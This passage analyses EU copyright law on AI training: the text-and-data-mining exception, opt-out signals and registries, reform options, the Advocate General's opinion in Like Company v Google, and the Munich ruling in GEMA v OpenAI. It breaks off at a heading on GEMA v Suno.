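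These calculations hold only if each government votes as its minister signed, which is far from certain. In Germany, for example, the justice ministry, not Weimer's office, is responsible for copyright law. A government might also want authors to be paid but object to a bill that charged small AI companies, or one that gave most of the money to publishers. The Commission would have to settle such points in its proposal, and each choice could lose votes.

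The vote on the 2019 copyright directive is another reason for caution. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Sweden voted against it, and Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia abstained. The Netherlands and Poland have now signed the call for stronger copyright, and Italy, Estonia and Slovenia each signed one of the earlier notes.

These positions may be consistent. Much of the opposition in 2019 concerned the rules that make platforms responsible for what their users upload, and Poland later challenged part of those rules in the EU Court of Justice and lost. Governments have also changed since then. But if a new bill reopened the dispute over platforms, these countries could support paying authors and still vote against the bill as a whole.

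## The text-and-data-mining exception of 2019

AI companies rely on the text-and-data-mining exception in Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Lawmakers wrote it with many uses besides AI training in mind.

### What counts as mining

Article 2 defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. For example, a medical researcher might use a program to search 100,000 articles for side effects of a drug, and a retailer might use software to measure how often customers complain about late deliveries in their reviews.

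Text and data mining requires computers to copy texts before analysing them, even if nobody wants to republish them. The EU's 2001 copyright directive already exempted some brief technical copies, but not a collection that a researcher builds and keeps for months. According to the 2019 directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, researchers and companies were unsure how much copying the law allowed.

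### The research exception

Article 3 lets universities, research institutes, libraries, museums and archives copy any work to which they have lawful access, in order to mine it for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. The organisations may keep their copies, for instance to check their results later, but must store them securely.

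An institute does not qualify for this exception if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results. Universities may still work with private partners.

Article 3 permits only copying, so a university that builds a dataset of photographs gains no right to put it online. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences of that name, has asked the Commission for a right to share such datasets so that others can reproduce the research (*Key Issues*, 2026). Rights holders would probably object that commercial developers could download the datasets too.

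### The general exception

Anyone may use Article 4 for any purpose, including a commercial one, but only with lawful access to the work. A freely available web page normally meets this condition, but an article does not if the developer bypassed a paywall to reach it. A pirated novel on a public website is a harder case, because anyone can open the page but the copy on it is unlawful. In its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament's legal affairs committee interprets lawful access as excluding pirated and infringing copies, though the directive does not say so explicitly.

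The exception also applies only if the rights holder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". For works publicly available online, an appropriate manner means a machine-readable one, and the recitals accept both metadata and a website's terms and conditions. A rights holder can also forbid mining by contract, because the ban on contrary contract terms protects Article 3 but not Article 4. *A Thousand Times No* (2025), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, points out that much of this wording is open to debate, including what "expressly" and "appropriate" mean and who the rights holders are.

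Finally, the developer may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. The directive sets no fixed period. A company that trains a new model twice a year could argue that it still needs last year's dataset. If a court found a recognisable copy of a picture inside the finished model, the company would have more trouble explaining why mining requires that copy.

Article 4 covers copying works and extracting data from databases, but not showing works to the public. A developer that lawfully trained on song lyrics therefore cannot rely on the exception when its chatbot displays those lyrics to users.

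### The three-step test

A three-step test from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also limits both mining exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. A use that fails any step needs permission.

The first step requires the law to define the permitted use narrowly enough. The second protects the ways authors ordinarily earn money from a work. The third allows some harm, and payment can affect how much. The conference that added the test to the convention in 1967 gave photocopying as an example. A firm might make a fairly large number of copies without unreasonable prejudice if the law gave authors equitable remuneration.

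Suppose a photographer sells pictures of ships to travel magazines. A program that counts the container ships in her pictures does not compete with her, but an image generator whose ship pictures are sold to the same magazines does. If the generated pictures copy nothing recognisable from hers, her lost sales result from competition, which copyright does not generally prevent. She has a better argument if she could have sold the developer a training licence, because copying her pictures for free deprives her of that fee.

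That argument is partly circular, however, because the market for such licences depends on the very rule that the test is supposed to judge.

### One picture on three websites

Suppose one of the photographer's pictures appears on her own site, on the site of an agency that licenses it to newspapers, and on a blog whose owner copied it without asking. She does not want AI developers to train on it.

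On her own site, a photographer can use robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages crawlers should not fetch. She can block all crawlers or only those she names. The file can prevent copying, but only if the crawler obeys it. If she blocks every crawler, her site also disappears from search engines. Blocking crawlers by name does not always solve this, because some companies use the same crawler for search and for AI. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) argues that publishers have little bargaining power against Google for this reason. A photographer who finds customers through image search has the same problem.

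She could instead write in her terms of use that nobody may train AI on her pictures. The recitals mention terms and conditions, which supports this approach, but developers can argue that an ordinary sentence is not machine-readable. That argument is weaker now that language models can easily interpret such a sentence, although reading the terms of millions of websites still takes more work than checking a standard signal. German courts have had to consider how far software must be able to act on an opt-out.

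The agency controls the robots.txt file and the terms on its own site. If it has not opted out there, a crawler may collect the picture even though the photographer blocked it on her own site. She can argue that Article 4 lets her reserve the use of a work wherever a copy appears. The developer can answer that a reservation is not "appropriate" if nobody who visits the agency's site could notice it. The directive does not settle this, so her safest course is to require the agency by contract to opt out.

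She can also put the opt-out in the picture's metadata, the information stored inside the image file. Photographers and news agencies commonly use the IPTC standard for this. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, stresses that IPTC data has travelled with images for more than 20 years. If the agency leaves the metadata intact, her opt-out reaches its site with the picture. A crawler normally has to download the file to read the metadata, so the developer would have to delete the copy after finding an opt-out.

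She controls neither the blog's robots.txt nor its terms, and her metadata may be gone. *Copyright & AI*, an article on the Disruptive Competition Project's technology-industry policy site, says that web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files. Yet her legal position may be strongest here, because if lawful access excludes infringing copies, the exception does not apply to the blog's copy and she did not need to opt out. But the developer cannot tell from the page that the blogger had no permission, and she will struggle to prove which copy the developer took.

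### Late opt-outs, conflicting signals and no payment

Many developers use datasets collected years ago. An opt-out that the photographer adds today does not remove her pictures from a dataset collected in 2020, and Article 4 contains no rule on how a later opt-out affects earlier copies. A developer might argue that it made its copy lawfully and still needs it. She could reply that every new training run makes further copies, and that each must qualify for the exception separately. Even if she is right, the dataset may not record enough about each picture for the developer to find hers.

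New opt-outs have a different problem, because website owners can choose among several formats with slightly different meanings. *LAION Round 2*, a blog post by the copyright specialist Paul Keller published by Wolters Kluwer, describes two that appeared in late 2025. The internet company Cloudflare introduced separate signals for AI training, AI input such as retrieved articles, and search. A group backed mainly by American publishers then released Really Simple Licensing, which adds wider categories for all AI uses or all automated processing.

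Signals can also contradict each other. One format, TDMRep, lets a site reserve all mining with a single flag. The Disruptive Competition Project gives the example of a site that sets this flag while its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawler. OpenAI cannot tell from the signals whether the owner wanted to make an exception for it or forgot to update one of the two.

Partly because of these faults, the British government shelved a similar plan for a mining exception with an opt-out, which it had favoured in December 2024. Respondents to its consultation had objected that individual creators could not opt out across many platforms and copies, according to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

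The photographer gets no money if she does not opt out. Under the directive's recitals, member states should not compensate rights holders for uses under its mining exceptions, because only research bodies benefit and the harm would therefore be minimal. That reasoning does not fit commercial training under Article 4. Opting out lets her refuse, but it is unlikely to bring her an income either, because a developer with billions of pictures will rarely need hers enough to negotiate.

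### Work on standards and a registry

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a group in January 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for AI preferences. The group planned to finish by September. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the group asked for final comments that month and got an unexpected response. By December, Keller wrote, the group's draft defined only two terms, one for building large AI models and one for search, and neither was close to consensus.

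According to IETF meeting notes, the group's chairs then proposed cutting the project back to a minimal version. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August 2026 draft, still warned that its contents did not reflect consensus. The delay is understandable, because a preference can decide whether copying is legal in the EU but may have little legal effect in other countries, so participants have very different stakes in the wording.

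The European Commission is also preparing a list of opt-out formats that AI developers should recognise, because the AI Act requires them to respect valid opt-outs. It will review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports that the Commission's consultation considered seven formats and revealed strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve the disagreement, and the Commission postponed the next workshop.

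CEPIC wants the list to include IPTC metadata. Picture agencies send their pictures to thousands of other people's websites, so they need a signal that travels with the file. The Disruptive Competition Project considers only robots.txt mature enough, which suits crawler operators, who prefer to check one file per site before downloading anything. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops.

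A registry could help with copies that have lost their metadata. The Commission published a feasibility study on such a registry in July 2026. According to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026), the study recommends a pilot that would begin with a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that handle registrations.

Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains the method. The photographer's software would compute a fingerprint from the picture itself, using an open standard called ISCC, and she would register it with her opt-out. A developer would compute the fingerprint of each picture it had collected and look for a match. The fingerprint survives compression, format changes, cropping and small edits, so the developer could recognise even the copy on the blog. The photographer could also change her choice by updating one record.

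She would still have to register her pictures, and the registry would not decide who owned them. *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, from the publishers' association STM, objects that the registry would be expensive and would not make AI companies comply. The second objection is more serious, since a developer that ignores robots.txt could just as easily ignore a registry. But a registry would make it harder for a developer to argue in court that it could not have known the rights were reserved.

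### Did lawmakers mean to include generative AI?

The Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. During negotiations, Parliament and the Council added the general exception, at first as an option for member states, and made it mandatory in the final deal of February 2019. That same month, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator that few people outside the field had reason to think about. Lawmakers therefore chose to help commercial text and data miners, but had hardly considered machines that would analyse authors' works and then compete with those authors.

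Opponents of a broad reading of the exception argue that lawmakers would not have allowed AI training without payment if they had foreseen it. They note that the recitals describe mining as a way of gaining knowledge and discovering trends. They contrast a retailer, who analyses reviews to learn about deliveries, with an AI developer, who analyses pictures so that its product can make more pictures.

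Supporters of the broad reading argue that training fits the definition because it computes statistical relationships between words or parts of images, which are hard to distinguish from "patterns, trends and correlations". The list in the definition is also explicitly incomplete. The recitals include "the development of new applications or technologies" among the uses of mining and state that legislation should be future-proof. Supporters treat the later production of pictures by a model as a separate act, for which the photographer may have a separate claim.

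The supporters have the better case on the wording alone, but their opponents do better with the three-step test. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a legal article, argues that generative uses are incompatible with the test's limits and raises particular concern about output that can replace the original works. One difficulty with this argument is that a developer copies works months before anyone knows what the model will produce or whom it will harm. A court would therefore have to decide whether harm from one product can make the earlier copying unlawful.

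The AI Act of 2024 also helps the supporters' case, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs made under Article 4 of the copyright directive. If training lay wholly outside Article 4, developers would need every rightsholder's permission, and a duty to respect opt-outs would achieve little. Wolters Kluwer's article on the registry accordingly treats this reference to Article 4 as confirmation that lawmakers consider the exception relevant to AI.

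But the AI Act did not amend the directive. Its recitals say that developers may use mining techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse content, but stop short of saying that all training is mining. One could read the exception as covering the collection and sorting of works but not the training that follows. That reading fits the words of both laws, though it would let developers build datasets that they could not use for their main purpose without permission. The Act's reference to the exception is better evidence of what lawmakers assumed in 2024 than of what they intended in 2019.

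In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, sided with the supporters. He found in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the three-step test did not require a different reading, but his opinion does not bind the judges.

### What each amendment would do for the photographer

Lawmakers could exclude generative AI from the exception, replace the opt-out with an opt-in, require payment for uses under the exception, or clarify what it already covers. The table covers a case in which the photographer's opt-out is valid and the copying takes place in the EU.

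| Amendment | If she has opted out | If she has not |
|---|---|---|
| None | She can refuse | Unpaid use, if the exception covers training |
| Repeal for generative AI | She can refuse | She can refuse |
| Opt-in | She can refuse | She can refuse until she gives permission |
| Paid exception that keeps the opt-out | She can refuse | Developers may use her work but must pay |
| Paid exception without an opt-out | Developers may use her work but must pay | Developers may use her work but must pay |
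| Clarification that training is covered | She can refuse | Unpaid use |
| Clarification that training is not covered | She can refuse | She can refuse, perhaps for past training too |

In *Culture Compass for Europe*, a speech on behalf of German authors' and performers' associations, Hornschuh (2026) calls on lawmakers to remove the exception so that a licensing market can develop. Hornschuh also says that nobody complies with it. Noncompliance is a better argument for enforcement than for repeal, because a company that ignores opt-outs might also ignore a duty to ask permission. Repeal would still help the photographer in court. She would no longer have to show that she had opted out properly, and it would not matter whether the developer took the picture from her site, the agency's or the blog.

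Repeal would require lawmakers to define generative AI, since the same model may translate, search and write. Developers would also turn to the remaining exceptions. They might argue that their training copies were temporary, or obtain datasets from research bodies that had copied under Article 3. Lawmakers would have to close these routes too to give the photographer a real veto.

An opt-in would have nearly the same legal effect, but it could include a standard way to give permission. The photographer could mark some pictures as free for training and others as available for a fee. Developers could then use these works without writing to each author. But they would lose the far larger number of works whose owners never respond, including many whose owners nobody can find.

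Opponents of this approach emphasise that loss. In the Meta-funded policy brief *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out because it spares developers from licensing every item and still lets authors refuse. Biga acknowledges that any rule must trade authors' gains against developers' and that the opt-out works only with clear, standardised signals. Biga also argues that authors keep their rights against infringing output. Those rights offer the photographer little if the generator has learned from her pictures but produces nothing that resembles any one of them. ITIF, an American technology think tank, also opposes broad mandatory licensing for training in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), and prefers measures against specific harms from output.

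A paid exception would help the photographer most if she has never heard of opt-outs, provided that someone can work out what she is owed. Payment would also make the exception easier to defend under the third step of the three-step test. If lawmakers abolished the opt-out at the same time, she could no longer refuse the use of her pictures. Creative Commons proposes a levy that would support a general fund for open information but give individual creators no right to payment. Nobody would have to trace each picture, but she might never receive any of the money.

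Clarification could affect past training more than the other options, though it sounds the mildest. Repeal would probably not affect earlier training. If lawmakers declared that the exception had never covered generative AI, the photographer could argue that developers had always needed her permission. AI companies would fight such a declaration for that reason, and lawmakers could limit it to future training. A clarification in the companies' favour would give her no new payment, but it could specify which opt-outs are valid and whether a reservation on her own site protects the copy on the agency's site.

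## Like Company v Google at the EU Court of Justice

Szpunar gave his reading of the mining exception in *Like Company v Google*, case C-250/25, the first case about generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). A Hungarian publisher had sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a Hungarian court asked the CJEU how EU law treats the training of such a system and its answers. The CJEU had not ruled by early December 2026.

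### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertisements, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. The company accuses Google of continuously infringing its rights through the chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024.

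Its example is an article of 21 July 2023 about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, naming both the website and the subject. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that some critics expected the dolphins not to adapt. None of this was in the article, and the figures are inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

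Like Company told the CJEU at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in its articles. It relies only on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive.

### What Article 15 protects

Only news publishers established in a member state hold this right, and it applies only to "information society service providers", broadly commercial internet services. A publication qualifies if it consists mainly of journalistic writing, informs the general public, appears under a single title, such as a newspaper's name, and has someone editorially responsible for it. Individual users may still share articles privately and non-commercially.

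The two-year term starts on 1 January of the year after publication. Protection for the dolphin article therefore expired at the end of 2025, and Like Company can now complain only about uses before then.

Publishers can often claim copyright too, but they must show that the text is original and that the journalist transferred the necessary rights to them. Article 15 doesn't require them to show either. In an earlier case about Italian rules on payments to publishers, Szpunar distinguished the Article 15 right from ordinary copyright and said it aims to give publishers a fair share of internet companies' revenue, according to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*.

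### The four questions

The regional court in Budapest decided on 10 March 2025 to refer the case, and the request reached Luxembourg on 3 April. CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as one about chatbot answers containing text "partially identical" to a publisher's website. In simplified form, the court asked:

1. Does a chatbot communicate a press publication to the public if its answer contains partly identical text, and does it matter that the model only predicts likely words?
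2. Does training a language model involve reproducing the publications used?
3. If so, does the text-and-data-mining exception allow it?
4. If a user's prompt refers to a publication and the answer displays some or all of it, has the chatbot's provider reproduced it?

The CJEU gave the case to its Grand Chamber of fifteen judges, reserved for especially important cases. The judges heard the parties on 10 March 2026, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*, a notice about Google's lawyers.

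### The role of an Advocate General

An Advocate General is a member of the CJEU who independently proposes a solution to a case before the judges deliberate. He takes no part in their decision, and they are free to reject his advice. AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports that they mostly follow such opinions, but they have departed from Szpunar's before. In *Pelham*, a dispute over a two-second music sample, he thought even a tiny sample needed the record producer's permission. The judges held in 2019 that a musician did not need permission for a sample altered so much that listeners could no longer recognise it.

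The judges began deliberating on *Like Company* on 3 November 2026. AFP expected a judgment within about six months, by roughly May 2027. The Budapest court will then decide the dispute itself. It must follow the CJEU's interpretation, which also binds other national courts that face a similar problem.

### Why he calls the training questions hypothetical

The CJEU answers only questions that a national court needs answered to decide the dispute before it. Szpunar advises the judges to reject the second and third questions as inadmissible, and the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons.

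The first is a lack of evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. The dolphin summary is weak evidence, because Gemini can search the web and the user had told it where to look. The second is that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers.

The second reason would have the wider effect if the judges adopted it, because publishers could never rely on Article 15 against AI training, even with perfect evidence and a valid opt-out. They would have to rely on copyright in the articles instead. Publishers can reasonably respond that Article 4 of the directive lists their right among those that the mining exception limits, which suggests that lawmakers thought mining could infringe it. The usual way to reconcile Article 4 with the second reason would be to say that some mining is an online use, for instance by a news-monitoring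 service, but that training a model is not.

### Training outside the EU

Szpunar discusses training anyway, to help the judges if they disagree with him, which is partly why the opinion has about 240 numbered points. He warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

He first considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so if an American company copies a Hungarian article in a data centre in Iowa, the starting point is American law. A developer could then avoid European opt-outs by training elsewhere, and a Hungarian author would need to find an act within the EU to sue over, which might be a copy on a European server or an answer to a European user.

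If the judges treat the training questions as hypothetical, they will have no reason to settle this question, and one of the largest gaps in the law would remain.

Szpunar concludes that Article 15 may govern the use of Like Company's articles in the chatbot's answers without breaching the territorial principle.

### Copies in training and in the finished model

On the second question, Szpunar finds that training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them. A developer therefore needs permission or an exception, and cannot simply argue that software "reads" as people do.

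He examines training together with the stages before it, and deals separately with the disputed question of whether the finished model is a copy. If it is, a company that puts the model on a server in Frankfurt would be copying the work in Germany, even if the developer had trained the model in Iowa. A Munich court has already found copies of song lyrics inside OpenAI's models. *Like Company* is a poor case for reviewing that finding, because the publisher's only detailed example is an answer made up largely of material that was not in its article.

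### How he applies the mining exception

Szpunar concludes from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that it generally covers the training of language models. He then explains what developers must do to rely on it, in more detail than the directive does.

Developers must have lawful access. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that this rules out getting round technical protection and using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large collections of unlicensed books). An ordinary blog does not look obviously illegal, so if a blogger copied a photographer's picture without asking, a developer might be able to use it from there unless the photographer had validly opted out.

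They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting within robots.txt that lets a website refuse certain AI uses by Google. He thinks a sentence in a website's terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. On that approach, the same sentence could be invalid in 2021 and valid in 2026 because software has improved. He thinks common standards would be ideal and are on their way, which seems optimistic given the slow progress at the IETF.

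He finds that training also passes the three-step test. He accepts, according to Schrepel, the rights holders' claims that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he notes that individual licences would be costly to arrange and that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such.

The first of these statements helps rights holders because it weakens the objection that such a market depends on the rule in dispute. It also makes it harder to explain why free training does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. The high cost of individual licences is only a partial explanation, since it may justify replacing millions of negotiations with a standard fee but does not show that the fee should be zero.

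### When a chatbot's answer infringes

Szpunar treats retrieval differently. He considers it an online use of a press publication when Gemini fetches an article to answer a question, so Article 15 applies, but it protects only the way the article tells the news. According to the CJEU press release, the purpose of Article 15 is to protect the publisher's investment without giving the publisher a monopoly on the news itself.

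He proposes that a provider can infringe the reproduction right in two ways. The first is if its chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall or an effective block on scraping. The second is if the chatbot's answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original.

If Gemini had fetched the dolphin article from the open web and replied that Kozsó hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton, Like Company would have no claim, because anyone may repeat those facts. If Gemini had retold the article paragraph by paragraph and kept its turns of phrase, the company might well have a claim. Rijo reports that paraphrase does not by itself make an answer lawful, so replacing some words with synonyms would not necessarily protect Google from a claim. If Google's software had bypassed a paywall to get the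 article, Google could have made an unlawful copy even if Gemini's answer only listed facts.

The second test helps publishers less than it appears to. Most people who ask a chatbot about the news want the facts, and a three-sentence answer in new words can be all they need. The publisher then loses the visit and the advertising income without any infringement. Similarly, a reader who believes the false details about the pool may never open the real article, but the chatbot invented those details rather than copying them from the article.

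Szpunar would usually find an infringement of the right of making available when the article's expression is "systematically" recognisable in answers to questions on its subject. A single answer would therefore not be enough, and a publisher would have to test the chatbot repeatedly. The press release gives no number of answers that would prove a pattern.

### Google's responsibility and implied consent

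The chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The CJEU used very similar language in 2021 about YouTube's responsibility for the videos its users upload. The comparison is fairly generous to chatbot providers, because YouTube hosts what other people upload, whereas Google's own system selects the articles and writes the answer.

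Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejects this. He notes that a publisher that blocks Google's bots may hurt its position in search results. Leaving a website open may therefore show only that the publisher wants readers to find it.

Like Company may gain little from winning that point. Szpunar thinks the company's dolphin example probably does not meet the test for infringement, and that Google seems to have suitable measures in place. The Budapest court will have to decide both questions, perhaps with better examples.

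### Criticism of the opinion

The most detailed criticism concerns economics. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that contain claims about the market and found that 18 of them cite no source. One of the most important claims is that publishers would have "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news.

Schrepel replies that a chatbot can use another publisher's article if one publisher refuses, while a publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers. Szpunar described that danger himself when he rejected implied consent. Five competition authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and Szpunar cites none of them. He also leaves out the European Commission's investigation of the same conduct.

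Schrepel acknowledges that lacking sources does not make the claims wrong, and that several are standard. His criticism also does not undermine Szpunar's definition of infringement, because whether an answer copies an article's phrasing does not depend on who has more bargaining power. But Schrepel has the better argument against Szpunar's claim that the result is balanced, which does depend on bargaining power. Google told AFP that publishers have many controls and can object to the use of their content. Google-Extended, for instance, lets a site refuse some uses in Gemini without leaving Google Search. But Google introduced it only in September 2023, three months into the period that Like Company complains about.

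A second dispute is about who should answer for infringing output. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that individual users should, rather than providers. The dolphin example supports this view about as well as any case could, because the user asked for a summary of a particular article. Users usually ask about a subject without knowing which articles the system will fetch or how closely it will follow them. The provider can limit the length of borrowed passages or compare a draft answer with its source, so it is better placed than the user to prevent copying.

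Before the opinion, some legal scholars thought the case was poorly suited to deciding such large questions. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the judges to be cautious and called the reference "factually murky". Szpunar's advice to leave training aside largely addresses this concern. But he then discusses training at length, and national judges may follow his reasoning even though nobody in the case has shown what Google trained on. He justifies the discussion by saying that an Advocate General's job is to assist the Court with everything it has been asked, and he labels his views as provisional.

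Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, objected to some of the questions Szpunar asked at the March hearing. The title refers to the usual separation between what goes into a model and what comes out. In the end the opinion kept that separation, with one set of rules for training and another for answers.

### What would be left for the ministers' law

Germany and its allies made their call two weeks after the opinion. If the judges follow that opinion, publishers will be able to use the existing directive, without new legislation, to act against chatbots that bypass paywalls or closely retell articles, and to hold the provider responsible. This would meet part of Weimer's demand for better enforcement.

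On Szpunar's reading, developers may train AI models without paying unless the rights holder has opted out. Only legislation could secure payment for rights holders who have not opted out. According to Schrepel, Szpunar remarks that a tariff may be preferable to individual deals when these are expensive to arrange. But a court that interprets the directive cannot create a tariff.

Legislation would also be necessary if the ministers wanted publishers to be paid for purely factual answers. That would be a larger step, because copyright has never protected facts. A law could avoid charging for facts as such by imposing a general fee on AI services, regardless of what each answer copied. Such a fee would be closer to the levy on copying devices than to a licence.

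Authors outside the press would gain less from the judgment. Article 15 does not protect novels, songs or photographs published outside the news. Their authors can sue under ordinary copyright when a chatbot reproduces their works, but the court's ruling on chatbot answers may cover only press publications.

The opinion would not give rights holders more information about training data either. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers those who want to check whether developers respect their opt-outs to the public summaries that the AI Act requires. Like Company's case suggests that rights holders may need more. The company could not show that its articles had been in Gemini's training data, which was one of the two reasons for setting aside its training claim. A presumption of use, like the one in the French Senate's bill, could have helped it with proof, but the claim would still have failed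 if training is not an online use.

AI companies have reason to welcome Szpunar's comments on continued access to content. A Google spokesperson told AFP that Szpunar recognises that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information, which is broadly right but omits his conditions. The companies cannot yet rely on his view as settled law. If the judges accept his advice and refuse to answer the training questions, the CJEU will have made no binding ruling on whether the exception covers generative AI. The Commission would then have to draft its bill without knowing whether a right to payment for training would add to authors' existing rights or replace a stronger right to refuse.

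## German court rulings on AI training

German courts have decided three cases on AI and copyright, and the results look contradictory. The collecting society GEMA won in Munich against OpenAI in November 2025 and against the music generator Suno in July 2026. A photographer lost in Hamburg against the builder of an image dataset in 2024, and lost again on appeal in 2025. None of these rulings is final.

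The courts applied Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which puts the EU's general mining exception into national law, and Section 60d, its counterpart for research.

### GEMA v OpenAI: nine song lyrics

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", two songs by Herbert Grönemeyer, Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. In its published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I treated it as undisputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics of all nine.

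GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. It reproduced most of the lyrics for five songs. For the other four, it got a chorus or some lines of a verse right and invented the rest.

OpenAI replied that users can provoke such answers. As an example, it wrote a prompt with 13 small riddles whose combined solutions formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, whose lawyers had obtained the lyrics with simpler prompts. The judges also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, and concluded that the models had memorised them.

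### Why the court found copies inside the model

German case law defines a copy as any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from the whole training set and contain no separate record of any lyric.

For the court, it was enough that simple prompts made the model output recognisable lyrics. It did not require a separate record of the lyrics, and it left open how memorisation works technically. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the music and is still a copy, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information across the file.

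The MP3 comparison is imperfect because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while ChatGPT mixed correct lines with invented ones. The court responded that an altered copy still counts as a copy, and that GEMA had obtained further versions of all nine lyrics with similar prompts.

It is harder to decide when a model contains a copy of a work. The court thought it could contain one even if extracting it required special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. On that view, a developer might be storing thousands of works that no ordinary user would ever see, and might not know which ones.

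Förster (2026) notes that some scholars agree with the court that memorised lyrics are copies, while Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* mentions criticism that the court took a "short-cut" to OpenAI's liability.

### Why the mining exception did not help OpenAI

The court distinguished three phases: preparing the training data, training the model, and using the model. It held that Section 44b generally covers the copies a developer makes while preparing the data, and that the developer may also extract information such as grammar and common word choices during training.

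But the exception allows only copies made for mining, and a lyric that stays in the finished model isn't used for any further analysis. OpenAI had described such copies as unintended. The court added that lawmakers had expected mining to cause authors only minimal harm, and that a lasting copy causes more.

The Munich Regional Court objected to training that memorises works, so a model that learned from the lyrics without retaining any of them could still benefit from the exception. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, summarises the ruling more broadly, as excluding the training process itself.

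The ruling could apply much more broadly, however, because the court wrote that the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology. Elsewhere, it accepted that researchers had not yet found a way to fully stop models from reproducing training data. Together, the two statements could rule out most unlicensed training of large models, but the court did not draw that conclusion and ruled only on nine lyrics.

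### Who was liable, and the appeal

The court held the two OpenAI companies responsible for the copies in the models and for the answers, because they had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models. A user who asks a simple question merely triggers the answer. A user who deliberately provokes a copy, as OpenAI did with its riddles, might be responsible instead.

OpenAI must stop using the lyrics in this way, disclose its related revenue and pay damages, in an amount still to be determined. It asked for six months to adapt, but the court refused. OpenAI had known of memorisation since 2021 at the latest and had received GEMA's warning letter a year before the judgment. By its own account it could train a new model in six months, and it could also buy a licence. The court rejected GEMA's smaller claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by naming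 them as authors of altered lyrics.

GEMA had also asked the court to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, but the judges declined because they thought the lyrics clearly fell outside the exception. The appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to HLC's case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

### GEMA v Suno: music from an American generator

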